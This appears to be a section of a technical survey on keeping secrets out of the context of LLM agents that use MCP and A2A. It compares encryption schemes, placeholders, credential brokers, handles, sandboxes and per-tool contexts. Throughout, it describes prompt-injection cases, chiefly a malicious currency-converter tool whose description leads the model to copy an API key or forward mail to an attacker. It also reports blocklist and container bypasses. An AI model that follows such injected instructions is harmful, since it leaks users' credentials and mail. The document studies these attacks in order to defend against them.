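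The specification requires servers to treat state returned by the client as if an attacker controlled it. If the state influences authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity and reject any state that fails the integrity check. The server may skip this protection only if tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail. Encryption is one of several formats a server may choose. If the server only signs the state, the client can still read it.

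Servers should also bind the state to the logged-in user, a short lifetime and the original request. These bindings stop one user from using another's state, but they do not guarantee that a client uses its own state only once. A server that issues a one-time refund, for example, has to keep its own record of completed refunds.

The project's Python SDK goes further than the specification and encrypts the state by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, it uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a default lifetime of ten minutes. The SDK also encrypts the user's identity, the server's name, the expiry time and a digest of the original arguments, and checks them after decryption. The associated data contains only the format version and a short fingerprint of the key. Unless the operator supplies a key, each server process generates its own and keeps it only in memory, so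 after a restart the server rejects all earlier state.

This encryption protects the server's data from the client, but not the user's data from the server, which wrote the state and holds the key. If the converter used `requestState`, the host could not read what the converter stored there, but the converter could still read every argument it received.

Encrypting state can limit what reaches the model's context. Körbächer notes that a well-designed client should not show the state to the model, but that ordinary application code may copy it into logs or conversation records. If a mail server put a customer's name into unencrypted state, the name could reach the context this way. If the state were encrypted, only an unreadable string would appear there.

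### Encrypting tool calls for each server

A host could encrypt the arguments of every tool call for the server that will receive them. MCP does not define a way to do this, but *End-to-End Encryption for HTTP APIs Using X25519 and AES-GCM* (Vasylenko, 2026) describes a general method for web services. The paper is an individual proposal from June 2026 with no formal standing as an internet standard.

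Each server publishes a public key. For every request, the client generates a temporary key pair and combines its private key c with the server's public key S:

Z = X25519(c, S).

X25519 lets the client and server compute the same secret number, Z, without sending it. The server computes Z from its own private key and the client's temporary public key. Both sides derive two AES-GCM keys from Z, one for the request and one for the response. They mix the server's web address into this derivation, so a key made for one server does not work for another.

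A header carries the client's public key, the time and a message number, and the associated data covers all of them. The server rejects a request if it is too old (the recommended limit is 300 seconds) or if the server has already accepted its message number. The nonce and tag add 28 bytes to each message, so bandwidth is not an obstacle.

Verifying the published keys is harder. A gateway that decrypts TLS traffic could replace the server's public key with its own, read every message and encrypt it again for the server. The client therefore has to check the key against another source, such as a fingerprint that came with the software. Because there are so many MCP servers, somebody would have to distribute and update a great many fingerprints. Anyone who stole a server's private key could also decrypt all the recorded messages that clients had encrypted for that key, so Vasylenko recommends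 replacing keys often.

In the invoice task, this method would hide the amount from a company gateway or hosting service between the host and the converter. It would not isolate the servers from each other any further, since the host already sends each call to only one server.

Payload encryption would also prevent a gateway from inspecting traffic to protect the user. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway between an agent and its servers that inspects every tool call and response. Such a gateway might detect an API key in a call to a currency converter. If the host has already encrypted the call for the converter, the gateway receives only ciphertext and cannot determine whether the call contains an amount such as 2,500 dollars or an entire email. Either the host would have to run the check before encryption, or the gateway would need a key, which would give its operator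 access to the data again.

Encrypting the body of an HTTP request also conflicts with MCP's transport rules, which require the body to be a single JSON-RPC message. A host and a server could instead encrypt individual arguments or use a different transport. ContextVM's *CEP-4 Encryption Support* describes one such transport, in which the client signs an MCP message and then encrypts it for the server. Other proposals add only signatures. For example, the abstract of *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) lists message signing and replay protection but not encryption.

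### What the routing headers reveal

Encrypting the body would still leave the HTTP headers readable to intermediaries. The July 2026 revision requires clients to copy parts of each request into headers, so that gateways can route it without reading the body. If the converter's author marked the two currency codes for copying, the call would include these headers:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: convert_currency
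Mcp-Param-From: USD
Mcp-Param-To: EUR
```

A gateway can see from these lines that the user is converting dollars to euros. The amount does not appear in a header, because MCP does not allow authors to mark arguments of the general type `number`. When a client reads a resource such as a file, the `Mcp-Name` header contains the resource's full address, which may include the name of a project or customer.

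TLS encrypts both headers and body, so someone listening on the network can read neither. Only intermediaries that decrypt the connection can read the headers, and today they can also read the body. But software often logs headers, and they would remain readable even if the body were encrypted separately.

The proposal that introduced the headers, which Model Context Protocol keeps as a historical record, advises server authors not to mark passwords, API keys or personal data, and warns that Base64 provides no confidentiality. A malicious author can ignore this advice, and a client that follows the specification must copy the value of any correctly marked argument into a header. If the converter's author marked the text argument that the model fills with an email, the email could end up in the logs of every gateway along the way. The author would gain nothing, since the converter receives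 the email anyway, but more people could read it.

MCP's developers intended this openness. The Agentic AI Foundation says an advantage of the new revision is that any proxy or policy engine can read and route a request. The headers are useful to an operator who wants gateways to enforce rules, but an operator who distrusts the gateways will want as few headers as possible.

### End-to-end encryption between agents

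Agents also send messages to other agents, often at other companies, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for doing so. An earlier version of the A2A specification required HTTP or HTTPS, which at best protects each connection separately. Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, objects that any gateway, broker or hosting provider that decrypts such a connection can read the whole message. This matters more between two companies than inside one, because neither company controls all the machines between them.

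Chapman proposes an extension to A2A based on Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted group messaging. Each agent publishes a package with its public keys. Another agent retrieves the package and uses it to set up an encrypted group of two or more agents. Each agent must sign its MLS messages with the same key that identifies it, so an attacker cannot join under another agent's name. Intermediaries on the network can see which agents are communicating, when, and how large their messages are, but not the content.

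The extension also attaches a purpose, and usually an expiry time, to the data. The receiving agent must check both, and the sender's signature reveals any change to them. However, Chapman states that cryptography does not enforce the purpose, because a recipient can ignore it after decrypting the message. Likewise, a converter that receives an invoice marked for currency conversion only could still use it for something else.

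Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) is a network layer that can carry both A2A and MCP messages. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Sardara and Betts, draft dated November 2, 2026) makes end-to-end encryption with MLS optional. With MLS turned on, messages stay encrypted even when they pass through shared routing machines, according to AGNTCY's own project description, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging*.

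Agents can therefore use end-to-end encryption, though it is an addition to A2A and an option in SLIM. The encryption ends at the receiving agent or server, so if SLIM carried the call in the invoice task, the routing machines could not read the copied email, but the converter could.

### Trusted hardware

Encryption in transit, encryption at rest and payload encryption stop protecting data once a program starts to process it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that whoever controls the machine can then read the plaintext in its memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted and prevents the operating system and the machine's operator from reading it. Flaws in the processor or physical tampering with the machine can still defeat this protection.

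The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in the protected area. A user's software can check the attestation before it sends any data. This proves which program will receive the data, but someone still has to examine that program to decide whether it is safe.

The effect of this in the invoice task depends on which program runs in the protected area. If the language model runs there, the provider's administrators cannot read the user's mail, but the model can, and its tool call must leave the protected area to be useful. The call leaves in the same way whether it contains the API key or only an amount.

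If the converter runs in the protected area, the company that rents out the computer cannot read the calls. The converter's author may also be unable to read them, if the attested program only converts currencies and returns the result. Somebody would have to inspect the program first, and the host would have to refuse any other version. Protected hardware would not stop a malicious program from forwarding its arguments to the author, and the program's attestation would still be valid.

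### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. For a function f and an input x, the user encrypts x, the server computes on the ciphertext, and decryption gives the result:

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) = f(x).

Homomorphic encryption would suit currency conversion well, because conversion requires only one multiplication. The host could send an encrypted 2,500, the converter could multiply it by 0.90 without learning the amount, and the host could decrypt the answer as 2,250. Some schemes give this result exactly, and others give it with a small error.

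Li and Tu (2026), in *Ciphertext-Based AI Inference Tool Design for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, propose an extension that would let MCP tools work this way. Their main example is a remote tool that classifies images:

1. A local server encrypts the image and keeps the secret key.
2. The client sends the ciphertext to the remote server.
3. The remote server runs a modified neural network on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result.
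4. The local server decrypts the result for the agent.

The remote server also needs a public evaluation key to compute on the ciphertext. Such keys can take up hundreds of megabytes, so the server receives the key in advance and can reuse it.

A single encrypted image can take up tens to hundreds of megabytes. MCP messages are text, so the client has to encode the image in Base64, which makes it a third larger, and send it in pieces of up to 32 mebibytes, measured before encoding. A sample response in the draft gives 57.1 seconds for one computation, but this figure illustrates the message format and is not a benchmark. The network also needs changes before it can run on ciphertext. Homomorphic schemes handle addition and multiplication well, so developers have to approximate other operations with polynomials.

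Li and Tu's design protects the user from a server that does its job correctly but might also read or keep the data. They explicitly exclude malicious tools that send data elsewhere. Their message format could also expose an access token, because it places the token among the arguments of the tool call. If a model writes those arguments, the token has to be in its context, where another tool's description could cause the model to disclose it. A host could avoid this by adding the token after the model has written the call.

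Homomorphic encryption is also the only real exception to the claim that a model has to read plaintext. In principle, a provider could run the agent's language model on an encrypted context without ever seeing the mail. The output would be encrypted too, so the host would have to decrypt it to learn which tool to call. If the converter's description had led the model to copy the API key into the call, the host would send the key to the converter, just as it would without encryption.

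In Li and Tu's design, the agent gives the local server only the path to the image file, so the image never enters an MCP message. This, rather than the homomorphic scheme, keeps the image from the agent's model. The model can direct the work without reading the image and has no image data to pass to another tool.

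## Keeping secret values out of the model's context

A model cannot reveal a value it has never read. Li and Tu's image tool applies this idea by giving the model only a file path, and hosts and servers can handle many passwords and keys similarly. This works when the model only has to move a value from one place to another, as it usually does with a login token or an account number, but not when it needs the content itself, as it does to summarize a message.

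To test a value v, replace it everywhere in the context C with an unrelated string p. If the model only carries the value, its output should be the same except that p appears wherever v would have appeared:

LLM(C with p for v) = LLM(C) with p for v.

A program outside the model can then put v back with no loss to the task. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the equation is a goal that may not always hold.

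In the invoice task, the API key passes this test but the amounts don't. The client's name passes if the model only has to put it at the top of a letter, but fails if the user asks which clients are companies. Even an account number fails if the model has to work out the country from its first two letters. A host can seal any value that passes, but it can only trim content the model has to understand.

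### How secrets enter the context

Most secrets arrive in tool results, as the API key does in the invoice task. Error messages are another source, since a server that fails to log in may return the failed request with the token still in it.

Logs normally stay on the computer where the server runs, but an agent may read them while debugging. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the running programs with their full command lines. One command line contained an Azure OpenAI key, which then stayed in the context for all later steps. Because the key was inside a longer shell expression, a scanner that looks for simple assignments could miss it.

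Skills can also expose credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that many frameworks run a skill's scripts directly on the user's computer, with access to environment variables and credential files. A script can therefore read credentials that nobody specifically gave it.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, searched for such leaks in the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. They used static analysis, which examines a program without running it:

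1. A tool called CodeQL turned each server's code into a database that the researchers could query.
2. Rules picked out possible secrets, such as variables named `api_key`, and possible exits, such as log messages, web requests and tool results.
3. A filter removed harmless matches, such as a counter named `tokens_used`.
4. Taint analysis followed each remaining secret through assignments, function calls and object fields to see whether it could reach an exit.

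The analysis flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%, as at risk of leaks. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and confirmed 192. They also report no false negatives, but checking flagged servers cannot reveal leaks in servers the scanner cleared.

| What the rule detects | Servers |
|---|---|
| A password, key or similar secret written to a log or the screen | 1,110 |
| Personal data written to a log or the screen | 628 |
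| A secret written into the source code | 293 |
| A sensitive value that flows to a web request, tool result or other external output | 43 |
| A read of a sensitive file, such as a credential file | 18 |
| The contents of a sensitive file that flow to an external output | 10 |

A server can break several rules, so the counts add up to more than 1,317. Most of the findings concern logs. Yan and colleagues stress that tool results can carry secrets to the model without any visible network call, but at most 53 servers, about 0.5% of the total, broke either of the two rules that cover this.

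Some of the 53 may not be leaks. In one of the study's examples, a server puts its key for the Brave search service into the header of a web request, which is probably how it logs in to Brave. A feasible path in the code shows that a secret could reach an exit, not that one did or that anybody received it, so the 12.4% is the share of servers with risky code.

### Replacing secrets with placeholders

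*LLMs don't need your secret tokens*, a June 2025 post by the software developer Frank Denis, proposes that a local server remove secrets from its results before the model reads them. The server follows five steps:

1. At the start of a session, generate a random key K and keep it only in memory.
2. Before returning a tool result, search it for values that match known secret formats, such as those of Amazon and Google keys.
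3. Replace each matching value v with a placeholder that contains Encrypt(K, v).
4. When the model calls a tool, find any placeholders in the arguments and decrypt them before the tool runs.
5. At the end of the session, discard K.

Suppose the mail server does this in the invoice task, replacing the API key in a message with `SEALED-9c41`, a shortened stand-in for the ciphertext. The model still reads the three amounts and adds them up to 2,500 dollars. If the converter's description leads the model to copy the whole message into an argument, the converter receives `SEALED-9c41` and cannot decrypt it, because K exists only in the mail server's memory.

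The converter still receives the client's name, which does not match any secret format. A key in an unfamiliar format would also get through.

The mail server's own tools are a more serious weakness. Step 4 applies to every tool on the server, including the one that sends mail. If a malicious description leads the model to forward the invoice to an attacker, as in the WhatsApp attack, the mail server decrypts the key before sending it. The server could avoid this by restoring secrets only in certain arguments, such as a login field, and never in the body of a message. A user who wanted to forward the key would then have to do it by hand.

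Legitimate transfers to other servers also fail. If the user asks the assistant to save the API key in the repository's settings, the repository server receives and saves the useless string `SEALED-9c41`, and may report success.

### Binding a placeholder to a destination

The host can enable such transfers by holding the real values and substituting them for the placeholders as it sends each call. It then has to decide which servers may receive which values. If it restored every value for every server, it would give the converter the API key, much as Claude Desktop decrypted one extension's keys for another.

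For each placeholder p, the host can therefore store the value v together with a list of permitted destinations:

Restore(p, d) = v if d is a permitted destination for p, and an error otherwise.

For the API key, the permitted destination d might be only the argument that takes the secret's value in the repository server's tool for saving secrets. Permitting the whole server would be too broad, because it may also have a tool that publishes text. If the host encrypts values instead of keeping a table, it can bind the destination to the ciphertext as associated data.

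The user or a fixed policy has to choose the destination. If the model could choose it, the converter's description could lead the model to choose the converter. The host also has to check the server's result, because even a permitted server might repeat the key there. If the host seals the key again before adding the result to the context, the model still does not read the key.

### What a placeholder reveals

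A placeholder can hide a value and still disclose something about it. Denis considers AES-CBC with a fixed initialization vector (IV) acceptable for this purpose. AES-CBC encrypts text in blocks of 16 bytes and mixes each block with the ciphertext of the one before it:

C₁ = E(K, P₁ ⊕ IV), and Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁).

Here Pᵢ is a block of plaintext, Cᵢ is the corresponding block of ciphertext, E is the AES cipher and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. C₁ has no previous block, so it uses the IV, which normally changes with every message. If the IV stays the same, equal values always produce equal ciphertexts, and different values that begin with the same 16 characters produce the same first block. The length of the ciphertext gives the approximate length of the value.

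Using the same placeholder for each occurrence of a secret lets the model match two invoices that contain the same key without reading the key. A malicious tool that receives both messages can match them too, and its author might conclude that the invoices come from the same client.

Repetition also lets an attacker test guesses. Suppose the server seals a four-digit code in one message, and the attacker sends the user other messages containing possible codes. If the attacker later obtains the placeholders, the guess whose placeholder matches the original identifies the code. This is feasible with only 10,000 candidates, but a long random API key has too many possible values.

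Denis prefers format-preserving encryption, which turns a value into another of the same length and character type. With the same settings, it also gives equal values the same result. Unlike authenticated encryption, neither method detects changes to a placeholder.

A fresh IV for each placeholder would hide repetitions, but it would also prevent the model from matching placeholders that stand for the same value. A table of random identifiers is a good compromise. If the host creates one identifier for each distinct value, an observer can recognize repetitions but not shared beginnings or lengths. Creating new identifiers in each session prevents the observer from matching values across sessions.

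### How well models work with placeholders

According to Denis, a placeholder leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. Xia and Park tested related methods on 200 synthetic tasks in which agents worked with files and commands. They compared generic labels, placeholders that name the type of data, and their own system, SlotGuard. SlotGuard keeps the useful parts of a file path, such as its extension, and replaces a credential with a fake one in the same format.

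| Model | Original data | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The low rates for plain placeholders are consistent with Denis, because the tests also hid file paths, branch names and other data that the model partly had to understand. For example, an agent needs to see file extensions to find a Python file. Newer models may also work better with bare labels. But if a host replaces everything sensitive with the same kind of label, many tasks are likely to fail.

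Finding the secrets was difficult too. In a separate test with 852 planted credentials, typed placeholders left 23.5% exposed because some credentials were split up or embedded in other text. Fake credentials in the right format did no better on their own. The leaks stopped when SlotGuard also kept a record of related fragments during the session. Xia and Park do not claim that SlotGuard detects every secret, and they note that format, repetition and surrounding text can still reveal information.

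SlotGuard protects data from the model provider and treats local tools as trusted. Its checks on restoring values rejected all 64 invalid attempts in one test and handled 23 of 24 harder cases in another. Neither test covered a malicious tool that asks for a credential through its description.

### Credential brokers

Placeholders deal with secrets that turn up in data. A broker can keep the credentials an agent uses to log in to services from reaching the agent. It is a separate program that holds the credentials and adds them to outgoing requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) explains that an agent with an ordinary API key can both use the key and reveal it. Its broker instead gives the agent permission for a narrow action, and the agent cannot export that permission for use elsewhere.

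*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a broker for AI agents in healthcare. Each agent runs in a container (a restricted environment for a program), and the broker runs in another container beside it. To call Anthropic's model service, for example, the agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. It also limits which destinations the agent can reach, how often and with how much data.

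In *aiAuthZ* (2026), agents refer to secrets by name, and a gateway fills in the real values only after it has authorized the call. The gateway cannot control tools that bypass it, but the agent's machine stores no long-lived credentials for those tools to use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware, with separate keys for each service. Trusted software determines which service the agent is contacting, so a manipulated agent cannot choose a false destination for a key.

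Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. It attaches each credential only to requests for a declared host. All 16 of their security checks had the expected result:

- A program without a credential made a successful authenticated request to GitHub.
- The program could not find the credential in its environment variables, in its own request or in the usual files.
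- Three websites that return whatever request they receive did not get the credential.
- A request to OpenAI's service failed because it had no credential attached.

A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The failure did not disclose the key, but it shows that someone must still configure each service correctly. The researchers did not test redirects to other websites or a declared host that an attacker had taken over.

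A broker does not limit what a credential permits. If a GitHub token allows its holder to delete repositories, a manipulated agent can ask the broker to delete one without obtaining the token. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend narrow permissions and a separate check of each action.

In the invoice task, a broker could hold the mail server's login token, so that a malicious converter on the user's computer would not find it in a file. The broker would also have to refuse requests from the converter, or the converter could open the mailbox through the broker. This would not protect the API key in the invoice, because the key arrives in a message and the broker does not manage it.

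### Entering a secret outside the host

A server sometimes needs a secret that nobody has stored yet. In MCP, a server's request for information from the user is called elicitation. In form mode, the host displays a form and receives the answers. MCP introduced URL mode in November 2025 so that the user does not have to type the secret into the chat. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to use URL mode, not form mode, for passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials.

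If the mail server needed the password for a second mailbox, URL mode would work as follows:

1. The model calls a mail tool, and the server responds with a message and the address of a web page.
2. The host shows the user the full address and asks for permission to open it. It must not load the page in advance.
3. The user enters the password on the page. The host must open the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from inspecting it.
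4. The server stores the password under the user's identity.
5. The host repeats the original call, and the server continues if it has the password.

The host learns that the user agreed to open the page, but not what the user entered. The November 2025 version had a separate message reporting that the user had finished. The July 2026 revision removed it, along with an identifier for the request. Servers can now recognize a repeated call from `requestState` or from their own records. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* notes that some developers had also used the old identifier to protect logins to other services, and now have to create and check their own identifiers.

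The link creates a risk. Suppose Ben asks an honest server to connect his calendar, but sends the resulting link to Ana. She approves access to her own calendar, and the server saves her token in Ben's account. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request, for example by comparing the login in the browser with the login used for the MCP call.

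URL mode keeps a secret from the host and the model, but gives it to the server that asked. A malicious converter could send the user to a page that asks for their mail password. The host has to show the page's domain, so an attentive user might notice, but the protocol provides no way to check whether the request is legitimate. A server may use URL mode only if the host has declared support for it.

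### Letting a program handle the data

A model can also write a program that calls the tools. In November 2025, Anthropic described this as a way to save time and context space. When the model calls each tool itself, a transcript of a two-hour meeting might pass through the model twice, once when it arrives and again when the model copies it into the next call. If a program makes both calls, the transcript stays in the environment where the program runs, and the model reads only what the program prints or returns.

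For the invoice task, the program might be:

```python
messages = mail.search("invoice")
total = sum(read_amount(m) for m in messages)
print(converter.convert(total, "USD", "EUR"))
```

The model would read only the number 2,250, so neither the API key nor the client's name would enter the context. Instructions hidden in a message could influence the model only if the program printed them.

The hard part is `read_amount`, which has to find the amount in each message without the model's help. This is easy if all invoices have the same layout. If the layouts differ, the model may have to look at a message to write the function, and any secret in that message then enters the context.

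A secret kept out of the model's context can still reach other tools. The model reads the converter's description before it writes the program. If the description contains a request for the source text, the model might add `messages` to the arguments of `convert`. The program would then send all three messages to the converter, including an API key that was never in the context.

In Anthropic's design, the host replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model reads them, then restores the values when the program passes them to another tool. Developers can also set fixed rules for where each kind of data may go. A rule against sending mail content to the converter would stop the attack. The execution environment needs a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which ordinary tool calls don't need.

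| Method | Who holds the real value | Effect on the API key in the invoice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The mail server or the host | The model reads only a stand-in | The detector may miss a secret, or a program may restore it for the wrong recipient |
| Credential broker | The broker | None | The agent can misuse whatever the credential permits |
| URL-mode elicitation | The server that asked for it | None | The server may be malicious |
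| Code execution | The environment that runs the program | The key stays out unless the program prints the message | The program can pass the key to another tool |

### Handles that pass through the model

Handles also keep data out of the context. A mail server could store a long message and return only a handle such as `msg_7f2c`. The model could then call the same server to archive or forward the message without the text entering its context. Another server that received the handle would have no message to look up.

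Handles became more important when the July 2026 revision removed sessions, which servers had recognized by an identifier in the HTTP headers. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argues that sessions had become unreliable. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while many desktop applications used the same session for as long as they were open. With handles, several agents can share one shopping basket while each has its own browser.

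The model has to read a handle to pass it back, so the handle can end up in chat logs, instructions to other agents and copied text. If the server accepts the handle from anybody who presents it, the handle is a bearer credential, and users have to protect it like a password.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes the resulting attack, in which an attacker guesses or obtains a handle that a server created for another user and presents it in their own call. If the server does not check who is calling, the attacker can read or change that user's data. In the invoice task, the converter's author could obtain `msg_7f2c` through a tool argument and then contact the mail server directly.

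The remedy is to bind the handle to a user. When Ana creates it, the server stores her message under

`ana:msg_7f2c`.

On each call, the server takes the user's identity from the verified login token rather than from an argument the caller could invent. If Ben sends Ana's handle, the server looks up `ben:msg_7f2c` and finds nothing, so Ana can leave the handle in a chat log without giving readers of the log access to the message.

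The same check protects against planted handles. In *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, Pik (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead the model to use an identifier the attacker controls. Ana's agent might then put her data into Ben's workspace. User binding prevents this because the server rejects Ben's handle when Ana's agent presents it.

Servers without a login cannot make this check, so Alexander recommends that they use handles with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. Guessing a handle is impractical because 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but anyone who copies a handle can use it until it expires.

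*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) treats a handle obtained through prompt injection as a valid credential. That is correct only for servers that do not check the user. The guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends, but does not require, that they enforce this by storing data under the user's identity.

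The older sessions were not always safer. Pik describes them as tied to the user, but Alexander notes that the project's Python software found a session by its identifier alone, so another logged-in user who had the identifier could take over the session. According to Descope, the official advice to bind identifiers to users is almost unchanged, but developers may now overlook it because a basket number does not look like a credential. Alexander cites a sample of 1,000 open-source servers in which 2.5% kept application data under a session identifier and would have to move it.

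User binding does not protect Ana from her own agent. A malicious description could still lead the model to call the mail server with `msg_7f2c` and forward the message to the converter's author. The call would carry Ana's valid login, so the server would accept it. MCP does not mark which strings are handles, which makes it harder for a host to restrict such calls. Alexander suggests a later proposal could add such a mark.

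## Separate processes and separate contexts for tools

A host can use a partition to limit what Ana's agent can pass from one tool to another. A partition divides processes or contexts so that one part can get another part's data only through a defined channel.

A simple test shows whether a partition protects a secret. Call the secret s, and let m(s) be everything that crosses the channel while the agent works. If

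m(s) = m(s′) for every other possible secret s′,

the receiving part learns nothing about s. In the invoice task, a different API key in the mail would not change the total of 2,500 dollars, so a channel that carries only the total keeps the key secret. A channel that carries a copy of the message does not.

Running tools in separate processes can stop them from reading each other's data directly, but the model can still pass data between them. Giving tools separate contexts limits this, because a model cannot copy text that its context does not contain. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the boundary that fails first. Its five boundaries separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions and other agents, and the whole system from its environment. If a converter tool's description includes a request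 for the source text, the boundary between agent and tool fails first. A stronger process boundary would not help, because no program has broken out of its process.

### What to keep apart

| Unit of the partition | What it keeps apart | What it leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The mail server's data and the converter's | Everything that one server can reach |
| Task | Today's invoices and next week's travel booking | All the servers that work on one task |
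| User or organization | Ana's data and Ben's, or two companies' data | All the data of one user or company |
| Sensitivity | Private mail and public web pages | All data with the same classification |

A host may need to partition by more than one of these units. In the GitHub attack of 2025, a single server gave the agent both a stranger's public comment and the user's private repositories. Partitioning by sensitivity would have separated them, but partitioning by server would not.

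### Separate processes

A container can take away a local server's right to open all the user's files. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine with these settings:

- The file system is read-only, except for named directories.
- The server can reach only the network addresses on an approved list.
- The server inherits no credentials or environment variables from the computer it runs on.
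- Limits on processor time, memory and disk space contain a program that misbehaves.

The converter does not need any of the user's files, so its container can be empty apart from the converter's code. The converter then cannot search the computer for the mailbox token. The mail server does need the token, which the operator can supply separately or leave with a credential broker.

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every way around a prohibition. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the method. Containers have flaws too. Rashidi cites one from 2024 in runc, a program many containers depend on, that let a specially built container reach the host computer's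 files. Developers have fixed it, but in a benchmark the survey covers, advanced models have found and exploited similar weaknesses.

Confining a server adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to write a call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tests a confinement system called GERMLINE on four official MCP servers without changing their code. In 780 calls, the confined servers returned the same output as unconfined ones, apart from the clock reading of a time tool. The median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds, depending on the tool, to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds, which is a large relative increase.

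The protection also depends on what the sandbox encloses. Pirch and colleagues tried five attacks on the agents' code, instructions, settings and credentials. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only one succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox. However, NemoClaw's skills share that sandbox, and one skill could read a secret that another had saved in a file. IronClaw confines individual tools that it calls directly, but not those it reaches through MCP servers.

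### What a perfect sandbox still receives

Even if a flawless container gives the converter no files, credentials or network connection, the converter still receives the API key if the model copies a whole invoice message into the call. The sandbox has worked as designed, because the converter needs to read its arguments to run.

Without a network connection, the converter cannot send the key directly to its author, but it can put the key in its result, which the host adds to the context. The model might then pass the key to a tool that can send data out, especially if the result also contains instructions to do so.

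A real converter may also need current exchange rates. If its author runs a rate service on the approved list, the converter can attach the key to its next request for a rate. If the converter is remote, a sandbox on the user's computer makes no difference, because the converter runs on a machine its author controls.

### The operating-system comparison

Pirch and colleagues conclude that agents need isolated contexts as well as isolated tools. They reach this view by comparing the parts of an agent with those of an operating system:

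| Agent | Operating system |
|---|---|
| Model | Untrusted user |
| Agent runtime, the program that runs the loop | Kernel, which controls access to the machine |
| Tools | System calls, through which programs make requests to the kernel |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context | Memory |
| Files | Storage |

On an ordinary computer, programs can process the same data in turn without reading each other's memory. Each passes its output to the next through a pipe or a temporary file. If the first program opens a protected file and passes on one line, the next program receives only that line. The four agents in the study instead keep every tool's result in one shared context.

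Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a scoped context that contains only the data the call requires, with explicit channels for input and output. The runtime could summarize or clean a result before passing it on, or run each skill in a fresh context with narrow permissions. They consider this feasible but did not build it. They also note that the channels are harder to secure because a model may follow any text it reads, whereas a processor can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to execute it.

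### One model and one context per application

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built *IsolateGPT*, a system with separate contexts, before Anthropic released MCP. Its applications resemble MCP servers because each consists of a natural-language description and functions that a model can call. Each application runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model instance, context and memory. A central hub keeps the system-wide memory and carries all messages between spokes.

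If the mail application needs a file from a cloud drive, the exchange works as follows:

1. The mail spoke sends the hub the name of the function it needs. It does not know which application provides that function.
2. The hub selects the drive application and returns the required formats for the request and the response.
3. The mail spoke writes a request in that format, and the hub delivers it to the drive spoke.
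4. The drive spoke checks the format, retrieves the file and returns a response.
5. The hub delivers the response to the mail spoke, which also checks its format.

The hub prompts the user to approve the initial request for help, the message and the response, although the user can save an approval for later. The components that carry messages are ordinary programs without a language model, so prompt injection cannot make them break the rules.

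Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system with a shared context, both using GPT-4. With the shared context, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each of which carried a warning. Those attacks could succeed only if the user approved them despite the warning, and the study did not measure how often users would.

In one case, a ride-booking application included instructions for the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. This worked in the shared context but not in IsolateGPT, because those instructions were never in the context of the competitor's model. The WhatsApp attack also relied on one tool's instructions affecting another tool.

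Separate contexts can also prevent accidental disclosure. In another case, a user had told a health application about recent heart surgery, and the shared system later gave this information to a travel application that had asked for personal information. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and the user refused. The travel application then lacked the name it needed for the booking, so the user would have had to type it in again.

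The hub remains a weak point. Its planner is a language model that reads the descriptions of all installed applications, and Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted them. Automatic scanners might not vet them reliably, since they missed nearly all of the ContextLeak descriptions. IsolateGPT is also not designed to prevent attacks within one application. If a malicious email takes over the mail spoke, it can only stop the attack from spreading.

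| Type of query | Queries | Average time, shared context | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several applications | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
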